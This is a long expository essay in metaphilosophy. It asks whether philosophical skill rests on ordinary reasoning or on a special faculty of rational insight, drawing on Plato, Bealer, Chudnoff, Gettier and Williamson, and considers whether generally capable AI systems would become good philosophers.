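# Whether philosophical skill is ordinary reasoning or a distinct intellectual capacity

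## What philosophical skill is and what each view predicts

Philosophical skill is the ability to propose good answers to questions such as what justice or knowledge is, and to tell good reasons for an answer from bad ones. Philosophers disagree about what kind of ability this is. According to anti-exceptionalism, philosophy uses the same cognitive capacities as everyday and scientific thought, trained and applied in its own way. Exceptionalism holds that philosophy depends on a capacity or method unlike those used in other inquiry. The dispute belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. It also bears on the practical question of whether AI systems will become good philosophers as they become more capable in general.

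### A definition and its repairs

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates takes Cephalus to define justice as telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Socrates then imagines a friend who hands over his weapons while sane, goes mad, and asks for them back. Nobody would think it just to return them, or to tell the madman nothing but the truth, so the definition counts some unjust acts as just. Cephalus concedes the point.

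His son Polemarchus revises the definition, crediting the poet Simonides with the view that it is just to give each person his due. The weapons are still, in a sense, due to their owner, so "due" has to mean something else. Polemarchus decides that it means what is fitting, which he takes to be good for friends and harm for enemies. Socrates asks whether a friend is someone who seems good or someone who is good. People misjudge one another, so if seeming good is enough, the just man will sometimes harm good people and help bad ones. Polemarchus then says that a friend must both seem good and be good, and Socrates turns to the claim that justice includes harming enemies. He argues that harming a man makes him worse as a man, just as harming a horse makes it worse as a horse. Since justice is the excellence proper to human beings, harming a man makes him less just. But justice can no more make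 people unjust than music can make them unmusical, so the two agree that it is never just to harm anyone.

Some of the reasoning is poor, perhaps on purpose. Midway through, Socrates argues that whoever is good at guarding money is also good at stealing it, so the just man is a kind of thief. The argument wrongly treats being able to steal as being a thief, but Polemarchus cannot find the mistake and admits that he no longer knows what he meant. The final argument is also weak. Polemarchus grants, in answer to a quick question, that harming a man always makes him worse in character, but a broken leg harms a man without making him unjust.

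The exchange contains much of what philosophers do. They judge imaginary cases, draw distinctions, and look for unnoticed premises. Proposing a definition and testing it against cases in this way is called conceptual analysis. Philosophers also build theories and weigh them against each other, which Socrates and Polemarchus barely begin to do. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes that work as moving back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles. The judgements carry some weight, but a philosopher may reject one to save a principle that is simple and attractive in its own right. The philosopher hopes to reach "reflective equilibrium", the state in which judgements and principles fit together as well as they can, though two careful people may reach different equilibria.

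### Armchair, a priori, intuition

Socrates and Polemarchus use the armchair method, which is inquiry by thinking, discussion and imaginary cases, without new observation or experiment.

Many philosophers describe the results of such inquiry as a priori, meaning known or justified without relying on experience as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts "All crows are birds", which a person can be justified in believing just by understanding it, with "All crows are black", which requires observing crows or relying on someone who has. A person needs experience to learn what a crow is, but that experience is not evidence that all crows are birds. A priori justification is also fallible. Kant may well have been justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, a claim many physicists now reject. Similarly, the claim that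 removing one bean from a heap always leaves a heap looks undeniable, but applying it repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a heap can have no beans.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) roughly defines an intuition, in the sense that concerns philosophers, as a mental state in which a proposition seems true in the way that it seems true that no square has five sides. This definition excludes an experienced nurse's hunch that a baby has an infection. Philosophers disagree about what this state is. David Lewis thought intuitions were simply opinions. George Bealer thought they were a distinct kind of conscious episode, such as people have when a law of logic at first seems neither true nor false and then, after a moment, just seems true. Rational intuition is a more ambitious notion. It is a supposed state in which a proposition seems true, or necessarily true, on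 the basis of understanding alone. Using the word "intuition" therefore doesn't commit anyone to exceptionalism. Nor does referring to an intuitive "faculty", if the word only means whatever mental process produces intuitions.

### Ordinary capacities

In *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, Williamson (2007) argues for anti-exceptionalism partly from evolution. Humans evolved under no pressure to do philosophy, he reasons, so their capacity for it is a more or less accidental by-product of other capacities, probably the ones they use in ordinary life. He traces knowledge of what could or must be so to everyday thinking about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Disciplines still differ in topic and method, as Williamson grants in a short popular statement of the view, and philosophy stands out for how relentlessly and systematically it applies common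 skills.

The philosopher McGinn, in *Philosophical Knowledge*, starts from a similar observation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Other disciplines grow out of older mental abilities. Historians, for example, rely on memory, on reading traces of the past and on a talent for narrative, all of which our ancestors had. McGinn looks for an older ability that philosophy could have grown out of and finds none.

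The two views disagree mainly about whether philosophy breaks down into familiar parts, and the conversation about justice supports Williamson. Someone who refuses to hand a drunk friend his car keys makes much the same judgement as Socrates does about the weapons. People also notice in everyday life that someone who seems kind may not be. *The Rules of Thought*, by Ichikawa and Jarvis, offers a more technical comparison. In 1947 Burt Shotton, manager of the Brooklyn Dodgers, believed that Major League Baseball had had no black players. When Jackie Robinson joined his team, Shotton saw that this contradicted his belief and dropped it. In 1976 David Lewis considered the orthodox view that the probability of "if A, then B" equals the probability of B given A. The probability of B given A depends only on the possibilities where A holds. But if the conditional is a proposition of the usual kind,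 it is also true in some of the possibilities where A fails, so its probability depends on those too. The two probabilities therefore cannot be equal in general, and Lewis rejected the orthodox view. Both men noticed an inconsistency and revised a belief, though Lewis's inconsistency was far harder to see.

Ichikawa and Jarvis also hold that much philosophy is a priori. Anti-exceptionalism about capacities is compatible with this as long as ordinary thought also includes a priori reasoning. Others dislike the label "a priori". In *The epistemology of thought experiments without exceptionalist ingredients*, Irikefe (2022) writes that Williamson places judgements about imaginary cases between the a priori and the empirical, because past experience shapes them without serving as evidence for them. Irikefe also writes that Herman Cappelen counts these judgements as empirical.

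Anti-exceptionalists also disagree about which ordinary capacities philosophy relies on. Williamson points to the imaginative skill with which people work out what others think and know, while Cappelen and Max Deutsch point to the practice of giving arguments. Irikefe finds the imaginative skill too prone to error and the practice of giving arguments too demanding, and proposes a trained responsiveness to reasons, which people acquire through upbringing, as they do good moral judgement. The claim that philosophy uses ordinary capacities therefore leaves open which ones matter, and anyone who wants to improve them, in a student or a machine, would need to know.

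### Capacities, transfer and reliability

The claim that philosophy uses ordinary capacities does not imply that anyone good at ordinary reasoning will be good at philosophy. Neither claim implies that philosophers' conclusions deserve the trust we give to ordinary ones.

Philosophical skill raises three separate questions: which capacities it uses (make-up), whether training on other kinds of task improves philosophical work (transfer), and whether those capacities tend to give true answers to philosophical problems (reliability). Shared capacities don't guarantee transfer. Typing and piano playing use the same fingers, but nobody becomes a pianist by typing. They don't guarantee reliability either, since the same eyes that see well on land see badly under water.

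People who agree about which capacities philosophers use may still disagree about how reliable those capacities are. Some experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to study judgements about philosophical cases, doubt that those judgements deserve trust. An anti-exceptionalist can reply that the same capacities produce our everyday knowledge of other people, so the doubt, if sound, would undermine most of what anyone knows. As Irikefe reports, Jonathan Weinberg and Edouard Machery answer that they doubt only judgements about strange cases, such as those that separate features which normally go together. Jennifer Nado replies that many everyday judgements share some of the features that make these cases troubling. Whoever is right, the fact that a capacity is ordinary does not settle whether it is reliable in philosophy, since it can work well on common cases and fail on odd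 ones. Ichikawa and Jarvis see no reason here to revise traditional methods, but they accept that ordinary resources can lead philosophers to extraordinary conclusions and that some extra caution may be wise.

### Four ways to be exceptional

Irikefe defines exceptionalism narrowly, as the assumption that philosophical knowledge comes from rational intuition, a special source found only in a priori disciplines. More broadly, the term covers at least four views that predict different things.

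Irikefe has in mind exceptionalism about insight. Its defenders usually hold that a rational intuition presents something as necessarily true or false, arises from a grasp of the concepts involved, and has a distinctive feel. On this view, better reasoning of other kinds helps philosophy only to the extent that it sharpens or corrects the insight. A machine without insight could repeat the verdicts of people who have it, but would have no verdicts to repeat on a new question.

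Exceptionalism about concepts is more modest. Bonjour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, distinguishes radical empiricism, which derives from W. V. Quine and denies that anything is justified a priori, from moderate empiricism, which allows a priori justification but only for matters of definition or meaning. If moderate empiricism is right and philosophy is wholly a priori, then philosophy requires only linguistic competence, the ability to understand and use the words of a language correctly, and new discoveries in physics would not help. Every fluent speaker has that ability, so philosophy would be unusual only in requiring nothing else. A machine that had really mastered the language would already have all the materials for philosophy.

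Some philosophical questions may also be beyond human minds because of cognitive closure, which is a mind's inability to grasp an answer because of how it is built. If so, no amount of practice will help humans, though a mind built differently might succeed. Machines could face closure too. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that only a conscious being can understand consciousness well enough to solve certain problems about it.

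Exceptionalism about method is the view that what sets philosophy apart lies outside the mind. Philosophers may be using ordinary capacities on answerable questions, but without anything like proof or experiment to show them when they are wrong. Carlsmith notes that a forecaster can practise on short-range predictions and check them, whereas philosophers, especially in ethics, never get that kind of empirical feedback. They can see which views become accepted, but not whether those views are true. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, worries about handing philosophy to machines because philosophy lacks an explicit method. A person can hold both this view and anti-exceptionalism about capacities, and many of the hard cases depend on that combination.

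### From ordinary capacities to AI philosophers

Bentham's Bulldog uses the phrase "philosophical competence by default" for the hope that AI systems will become good philosophers without special effort. Evolution selected people for a broad faculty of reason, never for true beliefs about philosophy, and philosophy came along with it; perhaps the same will happen with machines. Spelled out, the inference has three premises:

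1. Philosophy uses general cognitive capacities.
2. Gains in an AI system's general capability, the common level of performance that its scores on many different benchmarks indicate, improve those capacities.
3. The improvement reaches the use of those capacities in philosophy.

Therefore, sufficiently capable AI systems will be competent philosophers.

Anti-exceptionalism about capacities supplies only premise 1. Carlsmith elaborates on that premise by listing skills that philosophy shares with other fields, including mathematical rigour, a good forecaster's calibration and a good reader's sensitivity to language. But Williamson's argument concerns human beings. A machine may get a high score in a different way from a person, in which case the score is weaker evidence that it has the capacity a philosopher would use. Premise 2 therefore needs support from the study of AI systems.

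Premise 3 is a claim about transfer, and the absence of feedback matters most here. Developers can train a system with verifiable rewards, which are signals from an automatic check of the answer, such as a proof checker or a unit test. No such check exists for a definition of justice. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks it could go either way, points out that reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more coherent, and that coherent beliefs with a wrong starting point stay wrong. For example, a system could correctly work out every consequence of "justice is returning what one has received" and conclude that the friend who has gone mad should have his weapons back, without detecting the error.

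A quicker argument for the conclusion, which Carlsmith reports as the traditional one in AI alignment, is that systems that are better than humans across the board will be better at philosophy. That is true only because "across the board" includes philosophy. The argument doesn't show whether the usual ways of making systems more capable will produce such a system, or how much later philosophical skill would develop than other abilities. "Competence" in the conclusion also refers only to ability. Carlsmith separates the capability to do philosophy in ways that humans would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it, and expects the disposition to be the harder part.

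Even if premise 1 is false, it does not follow that machines must be poor philosophers. Language models might be well placed to do philosophy if it needed only mastery of concepts, and a limit on human minds need not apply to machines.

Philosophy includes tasks as different as judging whether to return weapons to an owner who has gone mad and proving a result about probability, so a claim about all of it is hard to test. Individual tasks are easier to examine, because we can ask which capacities each one uses, whether training in other fields improves those capacities, and how anyone could tell that the answer was right.

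## Plato's geometry lesson: reason as a source of insight

The oldest famous case for reason as a source of knowledge in its own right is a geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates has claimed that there is no such thing as teaching, and that people who seem to learn are recollecting what their souls already knew. Meno asks for proof, so Socrates calls over a slave boy who was born in Meno's house, speaks Greek and has never studied geometry. Socrates then draws a square with two-foot sides in the sand.

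### Doubling the square

The square covers 2 × 2 = 4 square feet. Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy answers that they would "clearly" be twice as long, so four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it holds four copies of the first one and covers 16 square feet instead of 8. The right length must lie between two and four feet, so the boy tries three, but 3 × 3 = 9. He then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates counts this as progress, because earlier the boy would have confidently repeated his mistake to any audience.

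Socrates goes back to the large square made of four copies of the original and draws a diagonal across each copy, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts a copy into two triangles of 2 square feet. The tilted square contains four of these triangles, so its area is 8 square feet, and the side they were looking for is the diagonal of the original square. Its length is √8 feet, or about 2.83 feet. No fraction equals √8 exactly, which may be why Socrates had told the boy that he could point to the line instead of working out a number.

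Socrates then concludes that the true opinions must have been in the boy already, since the boy gave only his own opinions and Meno confirms that nobody ever taught him geometry. Because he did not acquire them in this life, Socrates argues, he either acquired them before it or always had them. For now they are like a dream, but more questions of the same kind would turn them into exact understanding.

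The lesson is a weak argument for recollection. Socrates draws the diagonals himself, and the boy mostly says yes. If the soul learned geometry in an earlier existence, we would also have to ask how it learned it then. But the boy doesn't simply take Socrates' word for the result. At one point he says he doesn't understand, and Socrates has to go back and let him count the triangles. He doesn't learn the result by measuring either, since the drawing is one rough square in the sand and the reasoning applies to every square. Later rationalists (philosophers who think reason gives knowledge of the world that experience doesn't) wanted to keep this part of the story. An anti-exceptionalist can accept it too, since counting, comparing and following an argument are things people do every day. The boy's first answer, which was wrong, also presumably felt as obvious to him as the last one did.

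In 1964 the logician Kurt Gödel made a similar claim about set theory, the theory of collections in which mathematicians can state most of mathematics. Sets are abstract, so nobody can see or touch them, but Gödel held that we have something like a perception of them because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". He saw no reason to trust this perception less than the senses.

### BonJour on direct insight

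Laurence BonJour extends the idea beyond mathematics in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). One of his examples is that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. Someone who understands what the two colours are can see this without inspecting any surfaces. BonJour calls this rational insight into the nature of reality, and he denies that it comes down to knowing what words mean. A moderate empiricist would have to derive the result from definitions, but "red" doesn't seem to mean "not green, not blue, and so on", since a child can learn the word "red" without having a word for green.

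BonJour also has a general argument for a priori reasons, which he calls extremely simple on Information Philosopher's page about him. Suppose someone wakes up, sees a wet street and concludes that it rained in the night. She did not observe the rain, so she needs a reason to think that if the street looks like this, it probably rained. She may remember other wet mornings, but those memories help only if past mornings are a guide to a night that nobody watched, which she has not observed either. Further observations would leave the same problem, because if observation alone could justify her conclusion, the conclusion would not go beyond observation. So either some links from what we observe to what we do not are justified a priori, or nobody is justified in believing anything beyond what they directly observe.

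A critic can reply that a person may reason well without having a separate justification for the principle she reasons by. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a priori justification exists, which a moderate empiricist accepts, and not that this justification comes from insight. The argument also matters for the dispute over exceptionalism, because if BonJour is right, the woman looking at the street needs a priori reasons as much as any philosopher does. Rational insight would then be distinct from perception and memory, but it would be part of all reasoning, and philosophy would just rely on it more.

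The philosopher Paul Boghossian objects that "insight" names an achievement without explaining it. If we say that someone knows by insight that nothing is red and green all over, we have said that she can tell this just by thinking, but not how. He also raises a difficulty about logic. Suppose insight shows me that every argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" is valid. To apply this to a particular argument, I have to reason that if an argument has that form it is valid, that this one has that form, and that it is therefore valid. This reasoning has the same form, so I must already be entitled to reason in that way. BonJour can answer the second objection by saying that the insight is about the particular argument, so it doesn't have to be applied. In response to the first, he compares insight with consciousness, which nobody can explain either but few people deny. This comparison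 defends the claim that insight occurs, but it doesn't show that what seems to be insight is usually correct.

### Bealer on seemings and concepts

George Bealer tries to supply the missing explanation. He counts a conscious seeming as a rational intuition only if it presents its content as necessary. We expect a house to fall when someone digs away its foundations, but it doesn't seem to us that it must fall, so this expectation is not a rational intuition. In *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge* (1996), Bealer also distinguishes intuition from belief. It still seems to him that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, but he doesn't believe this, because it leads to contradictions. For example, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. He compares the case to the Müller-Lyer illusion,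 in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after you have measured them.

Not everyone finds such a state in themselves. Hunt points out that if intuitions and beliefs otherwise feel the same, a person couldn't tell which she had in a given case. The example about sets is suggestive, but someone who thinks intuitions are only inclinations to believe can say that Bealer still has the inclination but has overruled it.

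Bealer's best-known argument is that people who refuse to count intuitions as evidence undermine themselves. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, aims one version at followers of Quine, and attributes three principles to them:

1. A person's evidence consists only of experiences and observations.
2. A theory is justified if and only if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains most of that evidence.
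3. That overall theory is natural science, with the logic and mathematics it needs.

It follows that only natural science is justified. But the principles contain words such as "justified" and "evidence", which do not appear in the basic vocabulary of physics. The Quinean cannot define them in that vocabulary either, having rejected definitions and sameness of meaning as unscientific. The three principles are therefore not part of natural science, and by their own standard nobody is justified in believing them.

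A Quinean might respond by counting more as science, for example by treating the study of evidence as a branch of psychology. This response is less effective against Bealer's other argument. People would plainly be arbitrary if they accepted only what they saw and rejected touch and hearing because their theory, built from sight alone, didn't support trusting those senses. Bealer thinks empiricists treat intuition in the same way. Intuition has none of the faults that discredit reading tea leaves. One person's intuitions about particular cases are largely consistent, other people largely share the elementary ones, and observation rarely contradicts them.

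This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to do philosophy without trusting any judgement about what would count as evidence or knowledge. But one can trust such judgements without thinking that they come from a special kind of mental state. Williamson, for instance, relies on them while rejecting rational intuition.

Bealer still has to explain why intuitions should be true. He argues that their reliability cannot be a mere fact of nature, and imagines a creature who guesses whether extremely hard theorems are true. Its guesses are perfectly reliable because, unknown to the creature, superior beings on a distant planet cause it to guess correctly. But guessing that a theorem is true gives the creature no reason to believe it. He concludes that the link between a basic source of evidence and the truth has to be necessary.

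Bealer finds that link in what it means to understand a concept. Suppose a woman starts using a new word, "multigon", in her diary. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, and has never considered triangles. The word might mean any closed figure with straight sides, or only such figures with at least five. She then asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. If she fully understands her concept and is thinking clearly, Bealer says, it will seem to her that a triangle could be one if and only if the concept allows it. If it seemed otherwise, we would conclude that she had no definite concept after all or that something was clouding her mind. So fully possessing a concept partly consists in having mostly true intuitions, and this requires no mysterious contact with anything. People can also have a concept without fully understanding it. The philosopher Tyler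 Burge describes a man who has beliefs about arthritis but misunderstands what it is, because he thinks he has it in his thigh.

The guarantee covers only most of what a person would conclude after working her intuitions into a theory under very good cognitive conditions. Bealer doubts that individuals reach such conditions alone, and leaves open whether humanity will come close enough even over many generations. Even if full understanding of justice brings mostly true intuitions about it, we still need to know whether anyone fully understands it. Two philosophers who disagree will each suspect the other of misunderstanding the concept, like the man with the sore thigh. The woman's own usage settles what "multigon" means, but it is much less clear that anything similar settles what causation is or what we owe to strangers.

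### Chudnoff on what insight is like

Elijah Chudnoff emphasizes experience instead of concepts. *The nature of intuitive justification* (Chudnoff, 2010) starts from perception. If you see a friend smile, it looks to you as though she is smiling, and you also seem to see what makes this true, her smile. It may also look to you as though she is happy, but you seem to see only a sign of her happiness. Chudnoff calls the first kind of experience presentational, and holds that it gives you some justification for your belief just because of what the experience is like. Other evidence can still defeat that justification.

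Chudnoff thinks that some intuitions are presentational too. If *a* is less than 1, then 2 − 2*a* is greater than 0, and most people can see why: 2*a* has to be less than 2, so taking it away from 2 leaves something over. *Intuition, Presentational Phenomenology, and Awareness of Abstract Objects* contrasts this with believing on the basis of a calculation that √7 + √10 is greater than √3 + √17. The inequality as printed is false, since the sums are about 5.81 and 5.86, but this unintended error strengthens the contrast. Nobody would notice it just by looking, whereas a misplaced minus sign in the first example would be obvious at once. The last stage of the slave boy's lesson is also presentational in this sense, since the boy can see the four triangles that make the tilted square twice as big.

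The account fits philosophy less well. In a 2015 review of Chudnoff's book *Intuition*, John Bengson notes that Chudnoff excludes many cases in which an action simply seems right or wrong. People can be sure that it would be wrong to return the weapons to the madman without seeming to perceive what makes it wrong. Bengson suggests that an intuition need only present a claim as true. That would count the moral cases as intuitions, but it would drop the feature that made intuition resemble sight.

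Another worry is where seemings come from. Chudnoff discusses Peter Markie's example of two prospectors looking at the same pebble. It looks like gold to both, to one because he has learned to recognise gold and to the other because he badly wants it to be gold. If the wish has changed how the pebble looks, Chudnoff would accept that the second man has some justification for believing it is gold until he finds out about the wish. Alternatively, he would limit the principle to features more basic than being gold. A philosopher who has spent twenty years defending a theory may be in the second prospector's position, but without a test like an assay to check his intuitions.

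### The reliability problem

All these views face a problem that Paul Benacerraf raised about mathematics in 1973. He believed that to know something, a person must stand in some causal relation to what the knowledge is about. Numbers and sets don't cause anything, so if mathematics describes them, it is hard to see how anyone could know any mathematics. Benacerraf thought Gödel's comparison with perception did not help, because we have at least the beginnings of an account of how eyes pick up light from objects, but no similar account for sets. On Plato's view, the soul would at least have been acquainted with the truths of geometry, because it met them before birth.

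Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, explains why this version is no longer very persuasive. Causal theories of knowledge have trouble even with ordinary general truths, and Alvin Goldman, who invented the theory, meant it to apply only to empirical knowledge. Hartry Field's later version doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge. Field grants that mathematical objects exist, that our beliefs about them are true, and that we have some reason to hold them, then asks why our beliefs match the facts so well. He argues that if it appears impossible in principle to explain the match, that undermines the beliefs, whatever else supports them. The same challenge arises for beliefs about morality or about what is possible, and so for a large part of philosophy.

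Evolution can explain why eyesight is reliable, but Bealer doubts that it can explain why intuitions are. He imagines creatures whose intuitions about what is possible and necessary are systematically shifted, so that most are false, but whose behaviour is unaffected. They would survive as well as we do, so natural selection could not have favoured us over them. His own answer, the one about concepts, is probably the best that rationalists have where people fully possess the concepts involved.

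Chudnoff answers that an intuition depends on its abstract object without being caused by it. What the experience is like conforms to the object, somewhat as a drawing conforms to what it depicts. Witmer objects, in *Chudnoff on the Awareness of Abstract Objects*, that an experience can depend on an object in this way without making anyone aware of it. Suppose Amy hallucinates a brown dog while, by coincidence, a real brown dog stands in front of her. We could describe her as having an experience that by its nature can occur only if that dog is there, but she would still not be aware of the dog. Chudnoff replies that Witmer has only bundled a hallucination together with a dog, and that in real awareness the object shapes what the experience is like. We understand how a dog can do this, because dogs reflect light, but Chudnoff offers only a tentative suggestion about how a number could.

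Clarke-Doane doubts that there is a clear problem. A true belief is in danger of being false if the facts could easily have been different, or if we could easily have believed something else. Mathematical facts could not have been different, and perhaps evolution made our basic mathematical beliefs more or less inevitable. If so, we could not easily have gone wrong. *The reality of Field's epistemological challenge to platonism* (2018), however, maintains that Clarke-Doane has misunderstood what Field was asking for.

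Even if Clarke-Doane is right about arithmetic, the reply helps philosophy much less, because it depends on people being unable to believe otherwise, and in philosophy they often do. Clarke-Doane concedes something similar within mathematics. The best way of systematising our mathematical beliefs neither supports nor rules out the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and realists typically take no side on it. Many disputed questions in philosophy look more like the continuum hypothesis than like 2 + 2 = 4.

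### Doing without special insight

Ernest Sosa accepts intuition but treats it as something ordinary. To intuit something, on his view, is to feel drawn to accept it on the basis of understanding alone, because of a competence, or reliable ability to tell truths from falsehoods in some area. He doesn't find any further perception-like episode when he introspects. Chudnoff replies that Sosa is looking for the wrong thing, because an intuition is made up of thoughts and imaginings, just as a statue is made of clay and is not an extra object next to it. Manning insists that much depends on whether intuitions have the feel Chudnoff describes. When Manning failed to find it by introspection, Chudnoff conceded the point. He now defends the claim that intuitions have this feel as the best explanation of why working something out with understanding resembles seeing it. Sosa's competence would also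 explain much of that resemblance, but his view still needs an account of how the competence became reliable.

Herman Cappelen goes further in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012) and denies that philosophers rely on intuitions at all. He lists features that intuitions are supposed to have, such as a special feel, the power to justify without needing justification themselves, and a basis in conceptual competence alone. He examines a series of famous thought experiments and finds little sign of these features. He argues that philosophers give reasons for their verdicts or start from claims that everyone in the discussion already accepts. When they write "intuitively", they are usually hedging or could delete the word. Socrates' question about the weapons fits this account well, since he expects Cephalus to agree and reports no inner experience.

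Rationalists can reply that published arguments are a poor guide to what goes on in philosophers' minds, just as a report that the cat is on the mat doesn't mention the visual experience behind it. They can add that every argument rests on some premises that aren't themselves argued for, and that the reader has to recognise that each step follows. Both points are fair, but they leave open whether this recognition is a special state or just a good judgement. Cappelen's evidence does count against Bealer's remark that it is a truism that philosophers use intuitions as evidence, at least in Bealer's sense of "intuition".

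### What a machine would need

These accounts set different requirements for an AI philosopher. A system would meet Cappelen's by giving good arguments and recognising bad ones, and Sosa's by having a reliable ability based on understanding. Bealer's account mainly requires full possession of concepts. Someone could look for evidence of that by introducing a new word to a system through examples, as in the diary, and asking about a kind of case the examples left out. One correct answer would be weak evidence, because full possession requires the verdicts to stay correct across new questions as the thinker improves. Bealer also describes intuitions as conscious episodes, so his account, taken literally, excludes a system with no consciousness however well it answers. Someone could drop that part and keep the rest of his theory of concepts.

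Chudnoff's theory requires conscious experience. If a belief is justified by what an experience is like, a system with no experiences has no justification of that kind. It could still calculate, or rely on human testimony, as people do when they accept theorems whose proofs they have never followed.

Bentham's Bulldog raises a more specific worry. A system that cannot feel pleasure or pain might be unable to see that pleasure is desirable and pain is not, and so might get some of the most important questions in ethics wrong. The essay gives two replies. First, AI systems learn from human writing and will probably pick up many human intuitions from it. Current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. Second, if philosophy requires consciousness, we should build conscious systems and have them do it.

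The first reply is good enough for questions on which humans have already made up their minds. It is less convincing for new ones, such as how to weigh a form of suffering that no human has ever felt, because a system would have to extend our judgements without access to what prompted them. Perhaps it could, as a colour-blind person can learn a great deal about which colours clash, but the essay gives no reason to expect this to work in the hardest cases. The second reply requires us to know which systems are conscious, which is itself a disputed philosophical question. We would have to answer it before we could get help from the machines that are supposed to be better at such questions.

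## Gettier's counterexample: ordinary counterfactual thinking

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper that persuaded most philosophers to give up a standard definition of knowledge. He relied on two imaginary situations rather than new observations, and most readers agreed with his judgments about those situations. Many philosophers think these readers were using rational intuition. Williamson thinks they were only doing what people do every day when they ask what would have happened if things had been different. This is his main argument for anti-exceptionalism about capacities.

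### Smith, Jones and ten coins

On the standard definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, finds versions of this definition in A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm, and perhaps in Plato. He assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if she is justified in believing one thing, and believes a second because she deduced it from the first, she is justified in believing the second too.

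In Gettier's example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reasons for it. But he doesn't know it, because it is the coins in his own pocket that make it true, and he has never counted them.

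In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona.

To reach Gettier's verdict that Smith doesn't know, a reader has to follow a short deduction, keep what Smith believes apart from what is true, and apply the word "know" much as she would in deciding whether a colleague knew an answer or guessed it. These look like ordinary abilities. Gettier even gives a reason for his verdict, as Cappelen would expect. Still, someone could accept every fact about the coins and insist that Smith does know without obviously contradicting himself. A rationalist will say that the rest of us rely on an intuition here.

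### The argument in symbols

Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, argues that we need no such intuition. On his view, the verdict is a counterfactual conditional, a statement of what would be so if something else were so. Let G stand for "someone is in the situation that Gettier describes" and N for "someone has a justified true belief without knowledge". The symbol ◇ means "possibly", and □→ means "if the first were so, the second would be so". Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

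1. ◇G. Someone could be in Smith's situation.
2. G □→ N. If someone were, that person would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. Therefore ◇N. Someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

The definition implies that line 3 is false, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to reject the definition. The argument is valid because anything that would be true in a possible situation is itself possible. Line 2 is the most interesting, and it has the same form as "If I'd dropped the soup bowl, there would have been a mess."

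Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, recalls that at first, for a workshop in 2002, he tried to treat intuiting as a special way of knowing, like seeing. He looked for simple examples from outside philosophy, but every candidate had a complicated conditional structure. For instance, someone who considers an imaginary case and says "I am morally obliged to jump into the pond to save the drowning child" has found out that she would be obliged to jump in if she were beside the pond. He came to think that the structure of such judgements might explain what seemed special about them, without a special state of mind.

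He also used to put his audiences into a real Gettier case. He would begin a lecture by saying that he never used PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a disaster. Later he admitted that he had lied and had never given a PowerPoint presentation. So the audience had justifiably believed that he had never given a successful one, and this was true, but they had not known it. This is as good a counterexample to the definition as the case of Smith's coins, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a scenario.

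A rationalist can reply that the audience also needed an intuition about the real case. But then people would have the same kind of intuition whenever they said that someone had only guessed right, so it would not be special to philosophers.

### How imagination follows a supposition

Williamson uses an example to show how imagining something can be a way of finding out about it, even though people can imagine almost anything. Someone in the mountains sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have gone if the bush had not been there. She pictures the rock bouncing down the slope without the bush and concludes that it would have ended up in the lake. She could have pictured it looping the loop, but apart from removing the bush, she imagines the scene as realistically as she can. Williamson suggests that she relies on the same expectations that let people catch balls. She pictures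 the rock starting to move, forms an expectation of where it will go next, adds that to the picture, and repeats the process.

He doubts that this is a deduction from the laws of physics. Most people couldn't state the laws they would need. The rough physics behind their expectations is also false as a general theory, so they couldn't know anything by deducing it from that theory. But a habit of forming expectations can be reliable on a hillside even if it fails elsewhere.

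People use different abilities to think through different suppositions. To work out how Mary would react if you asked to borrow her car, you keep her wishes and beliefs as they are and consider the request from her point of view. To decide whether twelve guests would have made a large party, you imagine the twelve guests and judge as you would if you were there, without predicting anything. Similarly, a reader of Gettier's story supposes that Smith has his evidence, works out what he believes, and then judges whether "know" applies to him as she would with a real person.

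Counterfactual thinking would be hard to give up. Suppose a doctor says of a patient, "If he had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now." That is evidence that he took arsenic. "If he took arsenic, he has exactly the symptoms he has now" is not evidence, because he has those symptoms whatever he took. Anyone who rejects counterfactual judgements in general must therefore reject much medical reasoning as well as Gettier's counterexample. Williamson accepts that we are probably less reliable about situations that differ greatly from the actual world, so he would be more cautious about the stranger thought experiments in metaphysics than about realistic ones in ethics and the theory of knowledge.

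### Possibility and necessity

Philosophers also want to know what could not have been otherwise under any circumstances. For example, three plus three could not have been more than six, though Henry VIII could have had more than six wives. Hardly anyone outside philosophy asks about necessity in this unrestricted sense, but Williamson argues that it requires no separate faculty, because anyone who can reason about counterfactuals can already reason about it.

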